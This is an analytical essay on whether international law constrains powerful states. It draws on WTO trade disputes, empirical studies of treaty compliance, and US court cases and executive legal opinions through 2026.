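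China's rare-earths case ended without retaliation. China mined nearly all of these metals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and in 2010 it cut its export quotas by about 40 per cent. The United States, the EU and Japan, three of its largest customers, complained to the WTO in 2012 and won on appeal in August 2014. China complied on time, abolishing the quotas at the start of 2015 and the export duties that May. But it kept its limits on mining, and it had less use for the quotas by then because prices had fallen and smugglers were evading them. The case is therefore better evidence of prompt compliance than of constraint. In April 2025, China responded to new American tariffs by restricting exports of seven rare earths through licences, without first obtaining a tribunal's permission.

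These disputes are well known and not a fair sample. In them, the quality of the legal argument explains little about what happened after the rulings. Antigua won its case, as the EU did over steel, but only the EU could threaten $2.2 billion of trade and had an economy that could survive a quarrel with the United States.

### How the United States disabled the appeals body

The WTO's Appellate Body had seats for seven judges, three of whom heard each appeal. WTO members appoint the judges by consensus, so a single objection can block an appointment. By February 2018, according to Space War's *WTO chief urges US to avoid paralysing trade system* (2018), the Trump administration was blocking all new judges and complaining that WTO rulings unfairly favoured developing countries such as China. Nobody replaced the sitting judges when their terms ended, and on 11 December 2019 only one was left,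 too few to hear an appeal.

Because the WTO's appeals court has no judges, a losing state can block a ruling indefinitely by appealing it. A panel's ruling binds the loser only once the members adopt it, and they can't adopt it while an appeal is pending. Space War's *WTO faults US over Trump's China tariffs* (2020) reported that in September 2020 a panel upheld China's complaint about American duties on some $250 billion of its goods. The United States appealed the following month, so the ruling has had no legal effect. Other countries have done the same, including Indonesia in 2022, after it lost to the EU over nickel.

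The Biden administration and the second Trump administration both kept up the block. On 24 February 2026, the United States rejected a proposal to fill the vacancies for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). It was also appealing to the empty body against a ruling on its tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 climate and energy law.

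The count had reached 102 by 24 November 2026, and 132 members supported the proposal, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States said that the judges had invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and that it had found 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Its trade office, USTR, had said in *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that nobody had addressed the United States' fundamental concerns.

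Some of these complaints have support among other governments and trade lawyers, but the United States has not said clearly what would satisfy it. The paper on reform that it circulated in July 2023 contained no proposals, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). Its long campaign also suggests that WTO rulings sometimes constrained it, since a government has little reason to spend years disabling a court that it can ignore without consequence. However, attacking foreign judges may be popular at home whether or not their rulings matter.

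WTO members missed their own 2024 deadline for restoring the system. According to Trade β Blog, there were no known reports of progress between December 2024 and September 2026. Trade ministers spent a day discussing wider reform at a conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, with no meaningful result. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* described a similar outcome at a two-day meeting in October.

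Enforcement still works when the loser allows it. *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* concerns a dispute over olives in which the EU won the right to retaliate even though the Appellate Body was empty. Some members have also agreed to send appeals in their disputes with one another to arbitrators under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. The EU and China have both joined, so each can get a final ruling against the other, but the United States has not. In the EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), the EU said that the WTO had not guaranteed a binding decision with a right of appeal since December 2019. The EU had already changed its law in 2021 so that it could retaliate when an opponent appeals to the empty Appellate Body.

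American tariffs have sometimes ended for reasons that had little to do with the WTO. The US government introduced a 10 per cent surcharge on imports in February 2026, after the Supreme Court struck down many of its earlier tariffs. It used a law that limits such measures to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The surcharge ended on 24 July, when the time ran out, and the WTO (2026) closed its review in October as a result.

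Brazil is now trying the WTO again. At the November meeting it asked for a panel on additional American duties of 25 per cent on its goods, and of 12.5 per cent over allegations of forced labour. The United States objected, but it can do so only once, so Brazil can get the panel by asking again. If Brazil wins, however, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and so prevent arbitrators from authorizing the kind of retaliation they allowed in the cotton dispute. A law passed in April 2025 lets Brazil retaliate without the WTO's permission, but the American economy is more than ten times the size of Brazil's.

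## What studies of treaty and court compliance show

Researchers have also studied larger numbers of treaties and rulings, because a few famous trade disputes can't show how often the law changes what states do. By the early 1990s many had concluded that states mostly keep their treaties, even though hardly anyone punishes those that don't, but they disagreed about what this meant.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, set out the optimistic interpretation, later known as the managerial view. They admitted that nobody could verify how well states comply in general, since there is no obvious way to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan. They therefore assumed that states tend to comply, and argued that this was plausible. Officials save time by following a rule instead of working out each time whether compliance serves their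 interests. Officials have also usually spent years shaping the treaty to suit their own government.

On this view, governments seldom break treaties on purpose. The wording is often vague, and some governments can't do what they have promised. A government can end nuclear tests with an order, but to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent it must change what power companies and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors and money. Even a capable government may need years to do this. The remedy is therefore clearer rules, more openness and technical help, with little need for punishment.

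A dominant state can rarely claim that it was unable to comply with a treaty, but it can exploit vague wording. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to build missile defences in space, but a treaty with the Soviet Union banned tests of their "components". The Defense Department had a special legal unit check each planned test, and the unit usually found that the device was too weak to count as a component. Congress had insisted on a strict reading of the treaty, and the treaty probably limited the tests. But the unit's rules were secret, and Chayes and Chayes doubted that the United States would have accepted similar tests by the Soviets.

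### Why good compliance may mean easy treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought the managerial school had misunderstood why. They described a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She goes to fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

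Governments choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. To account for this selection problem, a researcher needs to know a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

Downs and colleagues modelled two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so each state must threaten a longer punishment. A threat to restore tariffs for two periods is enough to support a cut of 5 per cent, but even a threat to restore them forever supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but the general point is that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

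Arms control during the Cold War fits this account well. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. The second would have let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. The superpowers could comply with such treaties without changing their plans much. Downs and colleagues similarly argued that most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol.

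Later arms treaties are harder to reconcile with the theory of Downs and colleagues that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement. One treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe and another cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, though neither had much provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say what it would have done without the treaties. That is fair, but it also lets them set aside the best evidence against their theory. Trade supports the theory better, because when governments agreed to much lower trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for a losing state to block retaliation.

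They also disputed the claim that breaches are mostly innocent. After the great powers signed a naval treaty in Washington in the 1920s, one Japanese and one Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, which is too much to be explained by a misreading of the treaty.

### The dispute over currency restrictions

The best-known attempt to measure a treaty's effect concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s governing agreement. Governments that accept the article promise to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current expenses. Members can accept it at any time, or never, but cannot formally withdraw their acceptance. The IMF rarely punishes violations.

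Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that governments accept the IMF's Article VIII to convince investors that they will keep their currency markets open, and that investors trust them less if they later break the promise. In her yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in about 26 per cent of the years observed, and the others did so in about 76 per cent.

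That gap of 50 percentage points doesn't measure the treaty's effect, because governments that sign may already differ from those that don't. Suppose that half of all governments like open markets and would impose restrictions in 10 per cent of years, while the other half would do so in 80 per cent. If only the first half sign, the gap is 70 points even if the treaty has no effect. Simmons therefore took account of differences she could measure, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans. She still found that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 points less likely.

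Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) used the same data and found that governments changed their conduct before they signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signature. This fits the IMF's usual practice of waiting for members to lift their restrictions before urging them to sign. The treaty may therefore have screened for governments that already intended to comply.

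Some of what makes a government sign, such as its commitment to liberal economics, can't be measured directly. Von Stein tried to infer it with three linked equations. One predicts which countries sign, and the others predict restrictions among signatories and among non-signatories. If countries that were not predicted to sign do so, and also impose fewer restrictions than predicted, the model attributes both to an unmeasured cause and removes its influence. By this estimate, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had almost no effect after that.

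Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government that intends to comply when it signs may be tempted to cheat in a later crisis, and its promise may then deter it. They added that governments may lift restrictions before signing because they plan to sign, in which case the early change is partly an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had anticipated this argument and thought that a government building a reputation would be unlikely to let its conduct slip soon after signing, as many did.

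Simmons and Hopkins also objected to the statistics. Von Stein's first equation included a variable that identified signatories perfectly, so it had no valid solution. She had changed several things at once, including how she allowed for the passage of time. When they removed only her correction for selection, her estimate rose from about 13 points to 16, still far below 27. Most of the difference between the two studies therefore came from other choices.

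Their own method was to match each of 66 cases in which a country signed with a similar country that had not signed and had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. They found acceptable matches for between 42 and 47 of the cases. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1, so the effect could be very large or rather small.

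| Method | Estimated reduction in restrictions | What the estimate depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing all signatories with all others | 50 points | Both groups would have behaved alike without the treaty |
| Adjusting for measured differences | Up to 27 points | No important difference is missing, and the equation is right |
| Modelling unmeasured causes | 13 points, then almost none | Those causes follow an assumed statistical pattern |
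| Matching similar countries | 24 points | Matched countries do not differ in some important unmeasured way |

Matching is easy to understand but can fail badly. *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018) describes a dispute about whether telephone calls persuade Americans to vote. Researchers used matching to compare people whom campaigners had meant to call but never did with people whom nobody had meant to call. Neither group had received a call, yet their turnout differed by 5.6 points, so the groups still differed in some unmeasured way after matching.

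Braumoeller and colleagues then returned to Article VIII with a model that allows for unmeasured causes but assumes less about their pattern. They found both screening and a constraint that was smaller than Simmons had first estimated but lasted longer. This is probably the best answer available, and it suggests that a treaty with little formal enforcement changed what some governments did. But those governments wanted investors to trust them, and a state whose currency everyone already needs may care less about that.

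### Human rights and the wider record

Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) examined nearly forty years of data on 166 countries and found that those that ratified human rights treaties often treated people no better than those that did not, and sometimes worse. Hathaway suggested that governments win praise for ratifying while nobody checks their conduct very closely. If abusive governments ratify to deflect criticism, though, their poor records don't show that the treaties made things worse.

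In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons tried to separate the effect of ratification from the reasons for it by using factors that influence whether a country ratifies but should not otherwise affect how it treats people. She found improvements mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor secure autocracies, where citizens had a reason and a chance to use the treaties against their governments. The method works only if those factors do not affect how a country treats people in any other way, which is hard to prove.

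Comparing members with non-members also misses any influence a treaty has on states that never join. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010) points out that these states may adopt the treaty's standards anyway, which would make its effect look too small. Simmons calls the available remedies for selection bias "highly imperfect".

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (PNAS, 2022), Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects. They found that treaties on trade and finance had generally worked, while those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly had not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve the results.

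This is closer to what Downs and colleagues would expect than to the managerial view. It also fits the calculations about reciprocity, since a trading partner can withdraw a benefit, whereas the neighbours of a state that tortures usually can't. But a review of this kind can't fully correct the faults of the studies it covers. Governments may also put enforcement into treaties they already want to work, in which case adding it to other treaties would achieve less. Either way, the finding gives little reason to expect international law to constrain a dominant state, because enforcement is what such a state can best resist.

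### Counting obedience to courts

Even for court rulings, the compliance rate depends on how the researcher classifies each case. Suppose a court has issued 30 judgments, of which the losing states fully obeyed 18, partly obeyed 6 and ignored 6. The compliance rate is 60 per cent if partial obedience counts as failure and 80 per cent if it counts as success. It would rise further if the researcher included judgments that only declare that a state broke the law, since these require no action from the loser.

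Findings on compliance also depend on when researchers check. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to compensate Britain for two warships damaged by mines in the Corfu Channel. Albania refused for decades and settled only in the 1990s, after its communist government had fallen. A researcher would have recorded defiance in 1985 but might have recorded compliance in 2000.

Scholars who have examined the Court's judgments generally find that states obey most of them, at least in substance. But they have few judgments to study, since the Court decided only about one contested case a year during the Cold War, according to Simmons. Many of these cases also concerned boundaries that both governments had asked the Court to settle, so they provide little evidence of whether states comply in cases brought against their will.

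The permanent members of the Security Council have been in too few cases to calculate a useful compliance rate, but the pattern is suggestive. France accepted a 1953 judgment that gave two groups of Channel islets to Britain. The United States accepted the maritime boundary with Canada that it had agreed to let the Court draw. It rejected the 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's favor and only partly carried out a 2004 judgment about Mexican prisoners on death row. Russia ignored a March 2022 order to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. China has not taken part in any contested case.

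The permanent members of the UN Security Council obeyed rulings when they had chosen to go to court and little was at stake. A single compliance rate for all their cases would hide this pattern. The rate would also rise if a permanent member brought more minor boundary disputes to the Court, even if it remained just as ready to defy a ruling on war.

More recent research on regional courts suggests that domestic politics also affects compliance. Dothan, Kovac and Spruk, in *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, describe a 2023 study by Parente of Inter-American Court of Human Rights rulings that involved the military. As a presidential election approached, governments became more likely to comply if the public did not support the military and less likely if it did, so two equally sound rulings from the same court could get opposite responses.

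### Law in a crisis

Most of this evidence concerns money, trade and the treatment of citizens. *In the Court of World Opinion* (Appel 2012) tested the rules on force, where sceptics expect law to matter least. It classified international crises from 1946 to 2005 by whether each side had a legal right to use force. Leaders were less likely to begin large-scale fighting when the law prohibited it than when they had a right of self-defence. International organisations were also more likely to support the side with that right.

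Appel thinks this support explains the result. A state that expects help defending itself can more credibly threaten to fight back, which deters illegal attacks. But states with a right of self-defence have often just been attacked, and they would probably fight back even without a legal right to. Appel reported that his finding held up in several alternative tests, though it is hard to separate the effect of the right entirely from the effect of having been attacked. His explanation also gives less reason to expect restraint from a dominant state, which needs less help and has less to fear from those who help its victim.

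Chayes and Chayes recount that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, State Department lawyers advised that Soviet missiles in Cuba were not an "armed attack", so the United States could lawfully use force only with the approval of the Organization of American States. President Kennedy obtained that approval and began with a naval blockade instead of an air strike. Abram Chayes was the department's legal adviser at the time, so he was well informed but hardly neutral. Even so, he and his co-author claimed only that the law contributed to the decision, and wrote that it would be foolish to say the law had determined it.

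Appel reached a similar conclusion from his study of the crisis. If this conclusion is right, the law affected how a very powerful state acted but did not stop it from using force. But many lawyers thought the blockade was illegal too, and an air strike would have risked war with a nuclear-armed rival. A state without such a rival might have given its lawyers' advice less weight.

Dothan and colleagues have used a much larger body of evidence, 188 UN General Assembly resolutions on violations of international law between 1946 and 2023. They count a vote for one of these resolutions as compliance. This is a reasonable way to study which governments publicly support the rules, but it doesn't measure whether they follow them. A state that invaded another country could still score very well by voting to condemn every other state's invasions.

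### Why averages say little about dominant states

Even a perfect study of all states might show almost nothing about the strongest one. The United States can account for at most 31 of the 3,100 yearly observations in the Article VIII data, or 1 per cent. If the treaty made restrictions 13 points less likely in 132 countries and had no effect on the United States, the average effect across all 133 would be 12.9 points. No statistical test could distinguish this from a treaty that constrained every country equally.

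Researchers can instead follow one powerful state over a long period. Chayes and Chayes cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two hundred years of American foreign relations for commitments that had become inconvenient. He found only forty cases that raised a serious question of whether to comply. Chayes and Chayes took this as a sign that governments rarely face a choice between their interests and their treaties. Downs and colleagues could reply that the United States had seldom promised anything difficult. Forty cases are also a small basis for a general rule, and the United States was not a dominant state for more than half of that period.

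## International law enforced by a powerful state's own courts and officials

Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation all depend on foreigners being able to hurt a state that breaks the law. A state's own courts and officials can restrain it without that foreign pressure. If an international rule has become part of national law, someone can invoke it before a judge, and the government must then obey the judge or defy its own legal system. A president may find a domestic court harder to ignore than a foreign government's protest.

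### How a treaty reaches an arrest form

Koh divides the process into interaction, interpretation and internalisation. Suppose that airport police hold a foreign traveller for a week without telling her consulate, and the interaction begins when her lawyer complains that this breaks a treaty. A court then interprets the treaty as requiring a call to the consulate within a day. The interior ministry adds a box to its arrest form, and ten years later an officer ticks it and phones the consulate without ever having heard of the treaty. By then the state has internalised the rule, and it would take effort to stop obeying it.

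Officials can internalise a permissive reading just as thoroughly. Koh himself was the State Department's legal adviser in 2011. A 1973 law generally limits a president to sixty days of "hostilities" without Congress's approval. When American forces had been taking part in the bombing of Libya for three months, Koh told the Senate that the operation did not amount to hostilities. The dispute concerned American law, but a lawyer could read a phrase in a treaty just as narrowly.

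In her book on human rights treaties, Simmons thought a treaty mattered most when it encouraged citizens to organise, though it can also put an issue on a government's agenda and give litigants something to cite. People organise if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of winning, exceeds the burden of campaigning. Suppose that burden is 1. In a secure dictatorship, the right at stake is worth 10 but the chance of success is 2 per cent, so a campaign is worth only 0.2. In a settled democracy, the chance is 60 per cent, but national law already protects people so well that the treaty would add only 1, which makes a campaign worth 0.6. In a country between the two, a gain of 6 and a chance of 30 per cent make a campaign worth 1.8, so people organise.

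On this reasoning, human rights treaties should change little in the United States. But foreigners whom American forces detain or kill abroad often have few rights under ordinary American law, so a treaty could give them far more protection. They cannot vote in American elections, however, and usually need an American lawyer willing to take their case.

### What American law lets in

Countries differ in how they make international law part of their own law. British courts generally can't enforce a treaty until Parliament passes a law to carry it out, whereas the Dutch constitution lets judges set aside a statute that conflicts with certain treaties. The United States falls between the two. The Supremacy Clause of its Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", alongside federal statutes, and requires judges in every state to follow them.

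Customary international law entered American courts through decided cases. During the war of 1898, the navy captured two fishing boats off Cuba, the *Paquete Habana* and the *Lola*, which were then auctioned for $490 and $800. In 1900 the Supreme Court found that custom protected coastal fishing boats in wartime and ordered the government to compensate the owners. Justice Horace Gray wrote, "International law is part of our law." The case does not fit the sceptics' explanation that states spare fishing boats because their interests happen to coincide, since the navy had seized these boats and the court enforced the custom against the government. However, the government had little at stake, because the war was over and the boats were small.

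Gray also left the government a way to avoid custom. Courts were to apply it only where there was no treaty and no "controlling executive or legislative act or judicial decision". In 1986 a federal appeals court used this exception against Cuban refugees who argued that custom forbade their indefinite detention. The attorney general had decided to detain them, and the court treated that decision as a controlling executive act.

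Another case about a ship, *Murray v. Schooner Charming Betsy* (1804), established that if an act of Congress has more than one possible meaning, judges should choose one that doesn't violate international law. For example, if a statute lets the coast guard "detain vessels suspected of smuggling", a judge can read it as excluding foreign ships on the high seas. If Congress adds the words "including foreign vessels on the high seas", the judge can no longer read it that way, and the rule doesn't help the ship's owner.

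Treaties face two further obstacles. Judges can apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing, meaning it needs no further legislation, and they usually have to infer this from its wording. Congress can also override a treaty for domestic purposes by passing a later statute. Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer living in San Francisco, visited China in 1887 with a certificate that entitled him to return. A week before his ship returned in October 1888, Congress cancelled all such certificates. The Supreme Court accepted that this broke treaties with China but upheld the statute because it came later. The United States was still obliged under international law to honour the treaties, but no American court would order it to do so.

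### Why Hamdan won and Medellín lost

Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had been Osama bin Laden's driver, faced trial at Guantanamo Bay before a military commission created by order of President George W. Bush. His navy-assigned lawyer, Charles Swift, helped him sue the government instead of negotiating a guilty plea. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to three. The statute in which Congress had permitted military commissions required them to follow the law of war, which includes Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions. Article 3 forbids passing sentence on a prisoner without a "regularly constituted court", and the justices held that Bush's commission did not qualify. They also rejected the government's argument that Article 3 did not cover the fight against al-Qaeda, holding that it covers any conflict that is not between states.

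Eight days later, the Pentagon told the armed forces that Article 3 applied to all the al-Qaeda prisoners they held. Neither reciprocity nor retaliation can explain this change, since al-Qaeda was not going to treat its captives better in return and no government was threatening to punish the United States.

In October 2006 Congress undid part of the victory by authorizing new commissions and barring prisoners from relying on the Geneva Conventions in lawsuits against the government. One of the new commissions convicted Hamdan in 2008 of supporting terrorism, but it credited him with having already served most of his sentence, and he was home in Yemen within months. In 2012 an appeals court threw out the conviction because supporting terrorism was not a war crime under international law when he did it.

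José Medellín, a Mexican national on death row in Texas for murder, seemed to have a stronger legal position. The police had never told him of his right to contact his consulate, and Mexico had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over his case and others like it. In its 2004 *Avena* judgment, the court found violations affecting 51 prisoners and ordered the United States to review their convictions and sentences. President Bush then told the state courts to carry out the judgment, but Texas refused.

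In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Texas. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that *Avena* bound the United States internationally. The UN Charter says each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions, but Roberts read this as a promise of future action by governments and legislatures, which judges could not enforce. He also held that the president could not turn the judgment into domestic law without Congress. Congress did nothing, and Texas executed Medellín that August. Oklahoma's governor had spared the life of another of the 51 in 2004, so the judgment had some effect where local officials chose to respect it.

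President Bush opposed applying the Geneva Conventions in Hamdan's case and supported compliance with a judgment from The Hague in Medellín's, and he lost both times. The Supreme Court enforced international law only in Hamdan's case, because Congress had written the law of war into a statute on military justice but had never told state courts to obey judgments from The Hague.

### Lawyers inside the government

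A military lawyer who checks a target list can remove a hospital from it within minutes, while a lawsuit takes years. Government lawyers therefore have more chances than judges to make a state follow the law, but they also depend on the people they advise.

Early in 2003, the senior lawyers of the American armed services objected in writing to harsh interrogation methods. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small Justice Department office whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding, overruled them in a secret memo. That December, the office's new head, Jack Goldsmith, told the Pentagon to stop relying on the memo. Goldsmith and Posner would soon publish the sceptics' best-known book. Goldsmith's conduct suggests that who holds such a job can matter a good deal, though it doesn't refute the book, which left open whether officials want to obey the law.

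Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth evidently thought so too. In February 2025 he removed the top lawyers of the army and the air force and sought a new one for the navy, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. In November, NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at the command responsible for Latin America had doubted the legality of attacking alleged drug boats before the attacks began, and that more senior officials had overruled him. Nobody can show that the dismissed lawyers would have stopped the strikes, but an officer who has seen his superiors lose their jobs has an obvious reason to word his advice carefully.

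### The opinion on the boat strikes

President Trump authorized military force against certain foreign criminal groups in July 2025, and the first strikes on boats followed on 2 September. According to federal judge Paul Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued its written opinion on the campaign on 5 September. The office may have given oral advice earlier, but the written opinion came too late to prevent the first killings.

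The Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. If that were true, soldiers could lawfully kill cartel members as enemy fighters without trying to arrest them. Many specialists reject the claim because smuggling cocaine is a crime, not a military attack. The boat strikes had killed 234 people by the end of September 2026, according to *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (Klasfeld, 2026).

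No foreign government could force the United States to explain itself, but the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other groups could ask a judge to release the government's legal opinion on the boat strikes. On 30 September, Judge Engelmayer found that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy", according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo Secret* (2026). He rejected the claim that attorney-client privilege protected it. But he held that a privilege for communications with the president might protect all of it, unless officials had circulated it too widely, and he ordered the government to let him inspect the evidence in private.

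The government asked Engelmayer to reconsider, arguing that sharing the opinion within the executive branch could never forfeit the privilege and that identifying its readers to a judge would violate the separation of powers. On 27 October, he called each argument "baseless" and pointed out that his order had given the government an easy way to win if its account of the facts was true. The opinion was still secret then. Releasing it would only let the public read the government's reasons, because the suit is not about whether the killings are lawful. Relatives of two Trinidadian men who died in one strike raised that question more directly when they sued in Massachusetts in January 2026.

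The possibility of a court hearing may have influenced the campaign. In October 2025 the navy picked up two survivors of a strike, and the government sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. If it had held them as wartime prisoners, their lawyers could have asked a judge whether a war existed. But this possibility could protect only people who survived. After the first strike of the campaign, a second one had killed two men clinging to the wreckage. The White House defended it as lawful, although the Pentagon's own manual on the law of war gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. The second strike happened even though the military had thoroughly internalised this rule, in Koh's sense, decades earlier.

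### The prosecution of Nicolás Maduro

The OLC also wrote an opinion on 23 December 2025, before the raid on Caracas. The office thought it "unnecessary to address the issue" of whether the operation would comply with international law, because that law "does not restrict the President as a matter of domestic law". *The United States' Prosecution of Nicolás Maduro Moros* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), traces this position to an OLC opinion of June 1989, written a few months before American troops invaded Panama and seized its ruler, Manuel Noriega. The office had reasoned that the UN Charter was not self-executing and that the president could therefore order arrests abroad in violation of it.

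This reasoning confuses whether a judge can enforce a treaty with whether the president must obey it. The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". But the OLC's advice usually settles the matter within the government, and few people can challenge it in court, so a doctrine about what judges may do has in practice allowed officials to disregard treaties.

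Noriega challenged his capture. The trial court held that he could rely on a treaty only if it gave rights to individuals and limited the jurisdiction of American courts. It found that none of the treaties he cited did, so it never decided whether the invasion was legal. Maduro's prospects are no better. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Is Nicolás Maduro Immune from Prosecution in U.S. Courts?* says there is "no doubt" that his seizure violated international law, and says with equal certainty that he can still be tried. The Supreme Court has held since 1886 that an illegal capture does not deprive a court of jurisdiction. That case involved a man whom an agent had abducted from Peru, and the Court applied the same doctrine in 1992 to a man kidnapped from Mexico at the American government's behest. Many other countries' courts have also tried people after illegal captures, as Israel did with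 Adolf Eichmann, though some have dismissed such cases.

Immunity gives Maduro a better argument, because American courts recognise the customary rule that a sitting head of state can't face trial abroad. His lawyer, Barry Pollack, told the court on 2 September 2026 that this immunity did not flow "from goodwill that can be withdrawn on a whim", according to ABC News' *Maduro seeks to have charges dismissed under immunity claims* (2026). The prosecutors reply that the United States has not recognised Maduro as president since 2019, and that only the executive branch can decide whom to recognise. Courts have usually accepted that the decision belongs to the executive, as they did in Noriega's case.

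The danger is that the branch of government that prosecutes a foreign leader can also remove his immunity. France's highest ordinary court reasoned in 2025 that immunity can't depend on recognition by the prosecuting state, since any government could then allow the trial of a foreign leader by ceasing to recognise him. Transnational Litigation Blog accepts that the worry is real, giving the hypothetical example of Trump withdrawing recognition from Canada's prime minister in order to indict him. But it considers Maduro's case different because more than fifty other countries had also refused to recognise him and he no longer holds power in Venezuela. The first point is a good one, but the second is weaker because he lost power when American soldiers captured him, and a rule that let the captor benefit from this would protect very few leaders.

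A former leader keeps immunity only for official acts. Judges need not simply accept the government's view of which acts were official, since courts do not owe the executive absolute deference, as the legal scholar Chimène Keitner writes in Just Security's *Head of State Immunity and Maduro on Trial*. Drug trafficking is fairly easy to classify as private crime, but torture is harder. In October the prosecutors added a charge of conspiracy to torture, and they now argue that such conduct can't be official, partly because it violates universal human rights norms, as Prado (2026) reports in *Fiscalía de NY usa silencio del "Rodrigato" para pedir que se rechace*. But the American torture statute covers only people acting "under the color of law", so the government has to prove that Maduro used official authority while denying that he performed an official act. Some courts have accepted both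 positions together. The United States is therefore using international law against Maduro in a court that will almost certainly not let him invoke it to challenge his capture.

Judge Analisa Torres took over the case in late October after her predecessor, Alvin Hellerstein, died, and she kept all his orders in force, according to La Verdad's *Jueza Analiza Torres ratifica fecha de juicio y lapsos procesales contra Maduro y Flores* (2026). The prosecutors filed their latest answer on immunity on 30 November. The reporter Olivia Torres (2026) writes in *New York Prosecutors Strengthen Case Against Nicolás Maduro and Cilia Flores' Immunity Claims* that a hearing on the immunity motions is due on 17 December. If the motions fail, the trial is due to start on 14 June 2027.

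### Tariffs and a toy company

An American court did stop one policy that international trade law had not stopped. In 2025 Trump used a 1977 emergency statute to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. China, Canada and Brazil complained to the WTO, but no panel had ruled on their complaints before the Supreme Court did. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, brought by a family-owned maker of educational toys, the Court held 6–3 in February 2026 that the statute did not authorize tariffs, and the government had to stop collecting them.

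The company could not have won by citing the WTO agreements, because when Congress approved them in 1994, it barred private parties from using them to challenge the government in court. The justices decided only what Congress had permitted the president to do. Foreign exporters benefited because they happened to want the same outcome as an American importer with standing to sue. The case doesn't count as constraint under the definition used for international law, since the tariffs would have fallen even if no trade treaty existed. It is better evidence that a dominant state's government will obey its own judges on a policy it values highly, though the administration announced its 10 per cent surcharge the same day.

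### Russia and China

On paper, Russia's constitution gives treaties more force than the American one does. Article 15 makes them part of Russian law and gives them priority over conflicting statutes, so a litigant in Chae Chan Ping's position, relying on a treaty against a later statute, should have won in Russia. For years Russia usually paid the compensation that the European Court of Human Rights awarded to its citizens, though it was much slower to change the practices that had harmed them.

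Russia's Constitutional Court gave the state legal grounds for disobeying international law, as the Office of Legal Counsel did in Washington. In 2015 the court decided that Russia could refuse to carry out a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights that conflicted with the Russian constitution, and parliament soon gave it the power to rule on such conflicts. It used this power in 2016 against a judgment on prisoners' right to vote. In January 2017 it blocked an award of about €1.9 billion to the former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the state had broken up. Constitutional amendments in 2020 entrenched the constitution's priority over the decisions of international bodies. Russia left the European human rights system after invading Ukraine in 2022.

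Constitutional courts in Germany and Italy, like Russia's, have reserved the right to defend their constitutions against international judges, and a court can do this without being a tool of the government. The courts differ in how freely they can rule against their own governments. An Italian judge can rule against the cabinet, which a Russian judge can seldom do on a matter important to the president.

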